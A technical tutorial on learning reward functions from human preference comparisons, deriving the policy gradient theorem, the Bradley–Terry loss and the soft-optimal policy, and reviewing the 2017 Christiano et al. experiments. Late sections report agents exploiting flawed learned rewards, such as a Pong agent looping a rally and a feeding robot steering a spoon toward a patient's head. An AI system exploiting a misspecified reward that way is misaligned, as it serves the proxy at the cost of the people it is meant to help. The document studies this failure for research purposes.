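# Learning Reward Functions from Preferences by Gradient Descent, and the Link to Policy Gradients

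## Rewards, policies and the policy gradient theorem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying them out and receiving numerical rewards for the results. The reward is easy to write down for a board game, where a win can earn one point, but hard to write down for much of what people want from machines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead showed people pairs of short video clips of the agent, asked which clip they preferred, and fitted a reward function to the answers by gradient descent, the standard method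 of adjusting a model's numbers in small steps that reduce an error. At the same time, a second learning process trained the agent on the fitted reward.

Such a system has two sets of adjustable numbers. The reward parameters, $x$, define the learned reward function, and the policy parameters, $\theta$, define how the agent behaves. The policy gradient theorem gives the gradient of the agent's performance with respect to $\theta$. But the agent trains on the learned reward, so its final behaviour also depends on $x$ and has a gradient with respect to $x$.

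### The decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ (a board position, say, or a camera image) and takes an action $a_t$. It receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action only, whatever came earlier. The first state comes from a distribution $\rho$. A trajectory $\zeta = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ is the record of one run, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

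$$G(\zeta) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81.

A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. If the policy is a neural network, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The aim of training is to find a $\theta$ with a high expected return, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\zeta \sim p_\theta}[G(\zeta)]$, where $p_\theta$ is the distribution over trajectories when the agent follows $\pi_\theta$.

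The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under the policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Their difference is the advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Since $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's own choices, the advantages in any state average to zero under the policy.

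These quantities can be computed in a small example with one state and two actions, a and b. The learned reward is $x$ for a and 0 for b, so $x$ is the only reward parameter. The policy also has one parameter, $\theta$. The agent picks a with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because a run ends after one action, the action values equal the rewards, so $Q(\text{a}) = x$ and $Q(\text{b}) = 0$. The value of the state is $V = px$, and the advantages are $(1-p)x$ for a and $-px$ for b. With $x = 1$ and $\theta = 0$, the agent picks each action half the time, $V$ is 0.5, and the advantages are $+0.5$ for a and $-0.5$ for b.

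### The log-derivative step

To improve a policy by gradient ascent one needs $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$. In the two-action example this is a school exercise. In general it looks forbidding, because $\theta$ affects the return only through the probabilities of whole trajectories, and those probabilities involve an environment for which nobody may have a formula:

$$p_\theta(\zeta) = \rho(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

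Differentiating the expected return gives $\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\zeta \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\zeta)\, G(\zeta)$. The gradient applies only to the probability $p_\theta(\zeta)$ because the return $G(\zeta)$ of a given trajectory doesn't depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla_\theta p_\theta$ is not a probability distribution, this sum is no longer an average over trajectories, so we can't estimate it directly by running the agent many times.

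The repair is an identity from elementary calculus. Because $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, one can replace $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\zeta)$ with $p_\theta(\zeta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\zeta)$, and the sum becomes an average again:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\zeta \sim p_\theta}\big[\, G(\zeta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\zeta) \,\big].$$

The logarithm also turns the long product into a sum. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out for the training of language models, the terms for the initial state and for the transitions do not contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero. Only the policy's own terms survive:

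$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\zeta) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

This is why the engineer doesn't need to know the environment's dynamics. The dynamics still determine which trajectories occur, but the engineer can sample those trajectories by running the policy in the environment. The engineer records each trajectory and multiplies its return by a quantity that depends only on the policy, which is fully known. The average of these products over many runs converges to the gradient. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

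The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is called the score function in statistics. It is the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make action $a$ more probable in state $s$. REINFORCE moves $\theta$ along the score of each action in proportion to the return that followed, so a negative return moves $\theta$ the opposite way.

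One property of the score does most of the remaining work. Its average under the policy is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so no change in $\theta$ can raise all of them together.

The estimate above multiplies the score of every action by the whole return, including rewards that came before the action. An action cannot affect those earlier rewards, which are constants given the history up to step $t$. A constant times the score averages to zero, so the earlier rewards add noise to the estimate without changing its mean. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) derives the same result by differentiating the expected reward at each step separately. The reward at step $t$ can depend only on actions up to $t$,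 so regrouping the double sum pairs each action's score with the rewards from that action onwards. The discounted rewards from action $a_t$ onwards sum to $\gamma^t$ times the return from step $t$. Given the state and the action, this sum averages to $\gamma^t Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$.

### Baselines and the theorem

The zero-average property permits one more change. Take any function $c(s)$ that depends on the state and not on the action, and subtract it from $Q$. The expected gradient stays exactly the same, because

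$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, c(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big] = c(s) \cdot 0 = 0.$$

Such a function is a baseline. It adds no bias whatever its values are, even if it is a bad guess at anything. The restriction to functions of the state is essential to this argument, since a $c$ that varied with the action could not come out of the sum. The usual choice is $c(s) = V^\pi(s)$, which turns $Q$ into the advantage, and with it the policy gradient theorem takes its most common form:

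$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t, a_t) \Big].$$

The policy gradient is the expected value of the score function times the advantage, with later steps discounted. The advantage involves subtracting a baseline, a technique still used to train language models. *KL for a KL* (2026), for example, subtracts a baseline from a reward that compares the model's probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) with a second model's.

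The theorem goes back to Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, who wrote it as a sum over states:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad d^\pi(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

They drew attention to a term that is missing. A change of policy changes which states the agent visits, and yet the formula contains no derivative of $d^\pi$. The textbook account in Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains this by treating the visits as constant. That is a serviceable way to remember the formula, but it isn't why the formula is true. The proof by Sutton and colleagues lets the visits change. It starts from $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) Q^\pi(s,a)$ and applies the product rule:

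$$\nabla_\theta V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \big[\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a) + \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta Q^\pi(s,a) \,\big].$$

The action value is $Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V^\pi(s')$. Neither $r$ nor $P$ depends on $\theta$, so $\nabla_\theta Q^\pi(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \nabla_\theta V^\pi(s')$. The gradient of $V^\pi$ at one state therefore equals a local term plus a discounted average of the same gradient at the next states. Repeatedly substituting this equation into itself leaves only local terms, one for each state the agent might reach, weighted by the discounted probability of reaching it. The $Q^\pi$ in each local term accounts for the effect of the current action on later states.

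In the two-action example the score is $1-p$ for action a and $-p$ for action b. The theorem gives

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p \cdot (1-p) \cdot (1-p)x \;+\; (1-p)\cdot(-p)\cdot(-px) = p(1-p)\,x.$$

With $x = 1$ and $\theta = 0$ this is 0.25, which matches the result of differentiating $J = x\,\sigma(\theta)$ directly. A gradient step of size 1 moves $\theta$ to 0.25 and raises the probability of a from 0.5 to about 0.56. Santana works through a similar but slightly richer policy for a four-legged robot that reads a distance sensor and either walks or jumps. At one reading, the probability of jumping is 0.731. The robot jumps and receives a reward of 1, and one update with step size 0.1 raises that probability to 0.780.

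The example also shows why a baseline is useful. At $\theta = 0$, without a baseline, a single run gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 if the agent picks a and 0 if it picks b. With $V = 0.5$ as the baseline, either choice gives exactly 0.25. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change which action is better, but without a baseline the estimates become $5.5$ and $-5$. Their average is still 0.25, though it would take a great many runs to estimate it accurately. With the value, now 10.5, as the baseline, both estimates stay at 0.25.

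The value function is not always the best baseline. Sutton and colleagues suggest it only as what one should "presumably" use in practice, and *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) derives the optimal state-dependent baseline separately. The two differ even here if $x = 1$ and the policy picks a with probability $p = 0.731$. The baseline that removes all variance is then $(1-p)x = 0.269$, while $V$ is 0.731, and subtracting $V$ gives roughly three times the variance of using no baseline (0.042 against 0.014). All of these estimates have the same average, so the choice of baseline affects how many samples training takes but not the direction of the true gradient.

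### Entropy and the soft-optimal policy

Gradient ascent in the two-action example never converges when $x$ is nonzero. If $x$ is positive, the gradient $p(1-p)x$ is positive, so $\theta$ grows without limit and the probability of choosing a approaches 1. If $x$ is negative, the probability of choosing b approaches 1. The best policy therefore depends only on the sign of $x$. This makes it a poor starting point for studying how trained behaviour depends on the reward, because its derivative with respect to $x$ is zero everywhere except at $x = 0$, where it is undefined.

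Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning removes the jump. The entropy of a policy in state $s$,

$$h(\pi_s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

measures how spread out its choices are: zero if one action is certain, and largest if all actions are equally likely. The agent now maximises return plus entropy, with a temperature $\tau > 0$ that sets the exchange rate between them. In the notation of Yang, Gao and Yuan (2024), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, the soft value and soft action value are

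$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \tau h(\pi_{s_t})\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

Practitioners mostly add entropy for other reasons. It encourages exploration and helps to keep the agent from settling too early on a mediocre policy, as Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out. They also give the form of the policy that maximises the new objective, the soft-optimal policy:

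$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}\right), \qquad V^*(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\tau}\right).$$

The agent chooses actions in proportion to $\exp(Q^*/\tau)$, and $V^*$ is what makes the probabilities sum to one. A short argument shows that this is the maximum. With optimal behaviour from the next state onwards, a policy $\pi$ earns $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,[\,Q^*(s,a) - \tau \log \pi(a \mid s)\,]$ in state $s$. The formula for $\pi^*$ rearranges to $Q^* = V^* + \tau \log \pi^*$, and substituting this gives

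$$V^*(s) - \tau \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi^*(a \mid s)}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, which measures how much the two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only if they are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the agent's only optimal policy.

In the two-action example $Q^*(\text{a}) = x$ and $Q^*(\text{b}) = 0$, and the soft-optimal policy picks a with probability

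$$\frac{e^{x/\tau}}{e^{x/\tau} + 1} = \sigma(x/\tau).$$

At $\tau = 1$, the probability of picking $a$ is $\sigma(x)$. With $x = 1$, the agent picks $a$ about 73.1% of the time. The expected reward is then 0.731 and the entropy is 0.582, and their sum matches the formula's value of $V^* = \log(e+1) \approx 1.313$. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the probability of $a$ above 0.9999, and raising it to 10 lowers the probability to 0.525. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the policy approaches the earlier all-or-nothing policy.

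The policy gradient survives the change of objective, though for a reason worth seeing. The agent now averages a quantity that contains $\theta$ itself, through the term $-\tau \log \pi_\theta$. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves the general rule for such cases:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[f(a,\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, f(a,\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) + \nabla_\theta f(a,\theta) \,\big].$$

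The first part is the familiar one, and the second appears whenever the averaged quantity depends on the parameters. Here the second part is $-\tau \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, a multiple of the score, so it averages to zero. For a different $f$ it generally would not. For the two actions, the gradient is $p(1-p)(x - \tau\theta)$. It vanishes at $\theta = x/\tau$, so gradient ascent now has a finite stopping point. At $\tau = 1$, the trained policy parameter equals the reward parameter.

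### A model of comparisons

So far the reward $x$ has simply been there. To learn it from human judgments one needs an assumption that connects rewards to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who proposed it in 1952 for paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues applied it to pairs of trajectory segments. Write $R_x(\zeta) = \sum_t r_x(s_t, a_t)$ for the summed reward of a segment. The probability that a person prefers $\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_2$ is then

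$$P(\zeta_1 \succ \zeta_2) = \frac{e^{R_x(\zeta_1)}}{e^{R_x(\zeta_1)} + e^{R_x(\zeta_2)}} = \sigma\big(R_x(\zeta_1) - R_x(\zeta_2)\big).$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of the preference equal the difference in summed reward. A segment that totals 3 beats one that totals 2 about 73% of the time, and a segment that totals 5 beats one that totals 2 about 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. They do not discount the rewards in the sum, which assumes that the person does not care when in the segment the good or bad moments occur. This is a mild assumption for segments of one or two seconds, and they note that discounting would also have been reasonable.

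The model is still commonly used. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for self-driving cars, annotators mark which of two simulated drives has the more ethically appropriate sequence of actions. Its reward model uses the same formula, with the same undiscounted sums. Fitting $x$ to the annotators' answers is ordinary supervised learning.

In the two-action example each trajectory is a single action, so the predicted probability that a person prefers a to b is $\sigma(x - 0) = \sigma(x)$. At $\tau = 1$ this equals the probability that the soft-optimal agent picks a. But the first probability is a prediction about a human judge, while the second describes the agent's behavior, and only the second depends on the temperature $\tau$. At $x = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the predicted probability that the person prefers a is still 0.731, while the agent picks a with probability 0.881.

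### When the reward moves

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, write the expected return as $V(\theta; r)$, a function of both the policy parameters and the reward. The policy gradient theorem gives the derivative with respect to $\theta$ with $r$ held constant. The proof needed $r$ to be independent of $\theta$ so that the reward would drop out of $\nabla_\theta Q$. With the policy held constant instead, the expected return is linear in the reward, so the effect of changing $r$ is even easier to calculate.

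In a system that learns from preferences, both the reward and the policy change during training. Christiano and colleagues updated their reward estimate while the agent was training on it, and they chose policy gradient methods partly because these had already worked on problems with changing rewards. Each policy update still treats the current reward as fixed. Yang and colleagues contrast ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on fixed rewards, with their own problem, where someone chooses the parameters $x$ of the reward $r(x)$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*(x)$ changes with them.

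In the two-action example with $\tau = 1$, suppose $x$ rises from 1 to 2. If the policy stays frozen at $p = 0.731$, the expected reward rises from 0.731 to 1.462. If the agent retrains, it picks action a with probability 0.881 and the expected reward is 1.762. The extra 0.30 comes entirely from the change in behaviour. Neither a derivative with the reward held fixed nor one with the policy held fixed can account for it. The remaining question is how the trained policy, and every objective that depends on it, changes with the reward's parameters.

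## Fitting a reward to a fixed set of comparisons

The simplest way to learn a reward is to fit it to comparisons people have already made between pairs of recorded trajectories. Only the reward parameters $x$ are adjusted, and the agent's behaviour does not enter the calculation.

### The gradient of the comparison loss

Each record holds two trajectories, $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$, and a label $\mu$, which is 1 if the person preferred $\zeta_1$ and 0 if the person preferred $\zeta_2$. Christiano and colleagues also let people declare a tie, which they recorded as $\mu = 0.5$, and they left out pairs that people said they couldn't compare. Write $P_x = \sigma(R_x(\zeta_1) - R_x(\zeta_2))$ for the Bradley–Terry probability that the person prefers $\zeta_1$. The loss is the cross-entropy between the labels and these probabilities:

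$$L(x) = -\sum \big[\, \mu \log P_x + (1-\mu) \log (1 - P_x) \,\big].$$

Minimising it means choosing the $x$ under which the answers that people actually gave were most probable.

The reward parameters enter only through the gap in summed reward, $\Delta = R_x(\zeta_1) - R_x(\zeta_2)$. The derivative of the logistic function is $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, so the derivative of $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ with respect to the gap is $P_x - 1$, and the derivative of $-\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ is $P_x$. Weighting these by $\mu$ and $1-\mu$ gives $\mu(P_x - 1) + (1-\mu)P_x = P_x - \mu$. The chain rule supplies the rest:

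$$\nabla_x L = \sum (P_x - \mu)\,\big[\, \nabla_x R_x(\zeta_1) - \nabla_x R_x(\zeta_2) \,\big], \qquad \nabla_x R_x(\zeta) = \sum_t \nabla_x r_x(s_t, a_t).$$

The factor $P_x - \mu$ is the predicted preference minus the observed one. Moving $x$ in the direction of the bracket favours $\zeta_1$ over $\zeta_2$. If the reward is a weighted sum of measured features, such as a robot's speed and its distance from a target, the bracket is the difference between the two trajectories' feature totals. The fit is then ordinary logistic regression. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this approach back to 1973. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) also describes the training of today's neural reward models as logistic regression on reward differences.

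In the two-action example the reward is $x$ for a and 0 for b, so the bracket equals 1 and one comparison of a with b contributes $\sigma(x) - \mu$:

| $x$ | Predicted preference for a | Gradient if the person picks a | Gradient if the person picks b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | +0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | −0.269 | +0.731 |
| 3 | 0.953 | −0.047 | +0.953 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 | +0.993 |

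Votes that contradict the reward model's prediction have the largest effect on the gradient. At $x = 5$, a vote for a barely moves the parameter, while a vote for b has as large an effect as $e^5 \approx 148$ votes for a. Pairs with similar scores get a weight of 0.5. The weight approaches 1 for pairs that the model confidently ranks the wrong way round, and it vanishes only when the model confidently agrees with the label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is therefore not quite right to describe the gradient as largest for pairs with similar scores.

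If 73 people out of 100 prefer a, the gradient is zero at $\sigma(x) = 0.73$, or $x = \log(73/27) \approx 0.995$, and the fit settles there. But if all 100 prefer a, the gradient $\sigma(x) - 1$ is negative at every finite $x$, so descent pushes $x$ up forever, though ever more slowly. Christiano and colleagues limited their rewards with a penalty on large network weights, which they tuned until the loss on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

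Surprising answers get a lot of weight in the fit, but some of them are accidental. To account for this, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$. In the example at $x = 5$, this reduces the pull of a vote for b from 0.993 to 0.107, so it offsets about 17 votes for a.

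### Two gradients that look alike

The policy gradient also multiplies a number by a direction, but the direction is the gradient of the trajectory's log-probability, not of the reward. For one run of the agent, the policy gradient is $G(\zeta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\zeta)$, the return times the score function. Computing it requires the reward's value on that run but not its derivative, so the reward could come from a game's scoreboard or from a program that can't be differentiated.

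With the comparison loss, the engineer instead differentiates the reward along recorded trajectories. In a fixed dataset, the trajectories' probabilities don't depend on $x$, so there is no log-derivative step and no score function. In the two-action example at $x = 1$ and $\theta = 0$, a run in which the agent picks action a gives the policy gradient estimate $1 \times 0.5$, the reward times the score. A vote for action a gives the reward gradient $-0.269 \times 1$, the prediction error times the derivative of the reward. The engineer can compute the reward gradient exactly by going through the whole dataset, but usually has to estimate the policy gradient by averaging over a limited number of runs.

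The two cases differ in whether the parameters influence the sampling, and in some reward models they do. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) studies language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they score a response. Preference data contain no such reasoning, so the predicted preference is an average over all the chains the model might write, and the reward parameters determine how probable each chain is. The gradient therefore has two parts. One adjusts the scores, with the most weight on pairs whose observed preference is improbable under the model. The other is a policy gradient term, which raises the probability of reasoning that contributes to correct judgments.

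### The alternating procedure of 2017

Christiano and colleagues ran the two kinds of gradient updates in a continuous loop. They took clips for the next comparisons from the agent's latest runs and used each refitted reward as the new target for the policy gradient updates.

The reward was the average output of three networks, each fitted to its own random resample of the comparisons. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most. This was a crude way to find informative pairs, and in some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better. Because comparisons determine only differences in reward, the system also rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the agent trained on them.

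"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested the procedure on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from the agent and using it only to measure the result. With 700 human comparisons per robotics task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward favoured behaviour that usually leads to reward later. The Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons each. Agents trained on synthetic labels came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but never matched it on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human labels, the agent failed to beat the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the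 racing game Enduro, the agent did better with human labels than with the true reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so small differences in performance mean little.

The paper's main selling point was how little human time and money the method needed. People took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment according to the preprint, and about 0.1% according to the published abstract by Christiano and colleagues. For an Atari game, the labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25. The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips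 from 900 comparisons, which the researchers supplied in less than an hour.

### Current practice

Language models are now the main application, and the loss is almost unchanged. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual reward model assigns one score to a whole response, often using the network's internal state at the final token. So $R_x(\zeta)$ is a single output instead of the sum over time steps that Christiano and colleagues used, but the gradient formula is the same. The networks are far larger. Christiano and colleagues used two layers of 64 units for the robots, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives a range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

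Engineers have added corrections to the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a length penalty, because reward models tend to score longer responses higher, and a margin, which is a minimum gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. One way to add a margin is to subtract it from the reward gap inside the logistic function. With a margin of 1, a correct gap of 3 counts as a gap of 2, so a label that agrees with the model has a pull of 0.119 instead of 0.047.

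Labels that once came from people watching clips can now also come from expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checkers of task results (Zhao). The policy now starts from a model that already writes fluently, called the reference policy, rather than from random behaviour. Training maximises the learned reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, with drift measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zhao's statistical reason for the penalty is that it keeps the policy near the kind of responses the reward model was trained on.

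Practitioners still collect new comparisons, but in rounds rather than continuously. According to *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), it is standard to collect more preference data partway through training, because the improved policy's responses drift away from those in the original dataset.

### The policy that supplied the comparisons

That drift suggests that the gradient of the comparison loss omits the reward's effect on which pairs are collected. Each fitting step treats the pairs as given, but they came from a policy trained on an earlier version of the same reward. Suppose that in the two-action example the pairs come from two independent runs of the soft-optimal policy at $\tau = 1$. If the agent picks the same action in both runs, the two reward gradients cancel and the label has no effect on the fit. The runs differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p = \sigma(x)$.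 This probability is 50% at $x = 0$, 39% at $x = 1$ and 1.3% at $x = 5$.

Raising $x$ therefore affects the loss by changing both the predicted preference on every pair of different actions and how often such pairs occur. The formula for $\nabla_x L$ includes the first effect, the direct term, but omits the second, the policy-response term.

Christiano and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The policy reached situations that the early clips did not cover, where the reward was inaccurate because it had captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they repeated the same rally endlessly. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. Their Atari system trained the reward on only the latest 3,000 labels so that clips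 of recent behaviour had enough influence.

### Why refitting can still work

Given this omission, one might expect the loop to chase its own tail. Under two conditions it doesn't. The first is that people really do answer according to the Bradley–Terry model with some true reward parameters $x^*$. The average label for any pair is then $P_{x^*}$, and the expected gradient for that pair is

$$(P_x - P_{x^*})\,\big[\, \nabla_x R_x(\zeta_1) - \nabla_x R_x(\zeta_2) \,\big].$$

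At $x = x^*$ this is zero for every pair, whichever policy produced it. The expected loss on each pair is also minimal there, because cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted preferences. The policy affects how often each pair appears, but $x^*$ minimises the expected loss under any mixture of pairs.

The other condition is that the data cover the alternatives. Suppose that $x^* = 1$ in the two-action example but the current estimate is 5. A pair from the soft-optimal policy gives an expected gradient of $0.0133 \times (0.993 - 0.731) \approx 0.0035$. If people always compared a with b, the gradient would be 0.262, 75 times as large. Sampling from the policy makes the correction slow, but it has the right sign for every value of $x$, so descent with small enough steps still converges to 1.

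If the policy has no randomness, a mistaken estimate can become permanent. Suppose the true value is $x^* = -1$, so that b is better, but a few unlucky early labels leave the estimate at 0.5. The agent then always picks a, so every new pair compares a with itself and cannot correct the estimate. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by collecting the first comparisons (a quarter of the total in the robotics tasks) from an untrained policy and by adding an entropy bonus to keep the agent exploring.

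Feng and colleagues address the same weakness by changing how pairs are chosen. For some pairs, they draw one response from a version of the policy tilted towards high learned reward and the other from a version tilted against it. They draw the remaining pairs from the unmodified policy. With a reference policy that picks a and b equally often and a penalty weight of 1, their formulas imply that about 34% of the pairs are informative at $x = 5$ in the two-action example, up from 1.3%. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter language model, a practical version of the scheme cut annotation and computing costs by more than 40% in one of two training setups. The experiments used an existing reward model instead of human judges, so the saving with real people is still unknown.

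Sun and colleagues prove that, as comparisons accumulate, the reward learned by a neural network approaches the true one over most of the space of responses, apart from an additive constant that comparisons cannot determine. They assume a smooth true reward, a fixed numerical description of each response, and training that gets close to the lowest possible loss. Their bound on the error in a reward difference contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ lies between the true and predicted preference. The factor is 4 for an even contest and about 101 at $p = 0.99$, so close contests are much more useful for measuring the size of a reward gap.

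The theorem covers responses like those in the data, but training pushes the policy towards any response with a high learned reward, including responses unlike the data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted rewards for three simulated robots, using 52,326 synthetic comparisons for each. The rewards predicted between 93% and 98% of new comparisons correctly. But the robot trained on the learned reward for scratching an itch succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 97% for one trained on the true reward. In a feeding task, nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward tracked the signed distance to the mouth instead of its absolute size, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

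Adding new comparisons did not fix this problem in a preliminary experiment by Tien and colleagues, even though it looks like a failure of coverage. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them against one another and against the old data, and continued to train both the reward and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the robots still performed poorly. The experiment doesn't show whether the reward network failed to learn from the new labels, or learned from them but still had other errors that the policy could exploit.

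## How the optimal policy changes when the reward changes

The gradient of the comparison loss leaves out how the policy responds when the reward changes. Including this response requires the derivative of the trained policy with respect to the reward parameters $x$. Yang and colleagues derive it for environments with finitely many states and actions. They assume that training runs to completion, so that for every $x$ the agent follows the soft-optimal policy $\pi^*$ for the reward $r_x$.

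Learning a reward function from preferences is a bilevel problem because the outer objective depends on the solution of an inner optimisation, the agent's training. The standard approach differentiates the condition that the inner objective has zero gradient at its solution. This involves second derivatives and usually requires the inner objective to be strongly convex (curved upward everywhere, with a single minimum). The expected return doesn't meet this requirement as a function of the policy, even with an entropy bonus. Yang and colleagues instead start from an equation that the optimal value satisfies.

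### The optimal value as a fixed point

Writing out $Q^*$ in the formula for the soft-optimal value $V^*$ gives the soft Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{r_x(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')}{\tau}\right).$$

$V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, so there is no explicit formula to differentiate. The right-hand side maps any guess $v$ at the values to a new guess, $F_x(v)$. $V^*$ is the fixed point of $F_x$, the guess that $F_x$ leaves unchanged.

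Before differentiating a fixed point, one has to know that there is exactly one and that it moves smoothly with $x$. Both facts follow from the derivative of $F_x$ with respect to the guess:

$$\frac{\partial F_x(v)(s)}{\partial v(s')} = \gamma \sum_a w(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a),$$

where the weights $w(a \mid s)$ are proportional to the exponentials in the Bellman equation and sum to one. The transition probabilities also sum to one over the next states, so for each $s$ these derivatives are non-negative and sum to $\gamma$. If two guesses differ by at most $\delta$ in any state, their images under $F_x$ therefore differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. A map with this property, for $\gamma$ below 1, is a contraction. It has a single fixed point, and repeated application reaches that point from any starting guess.

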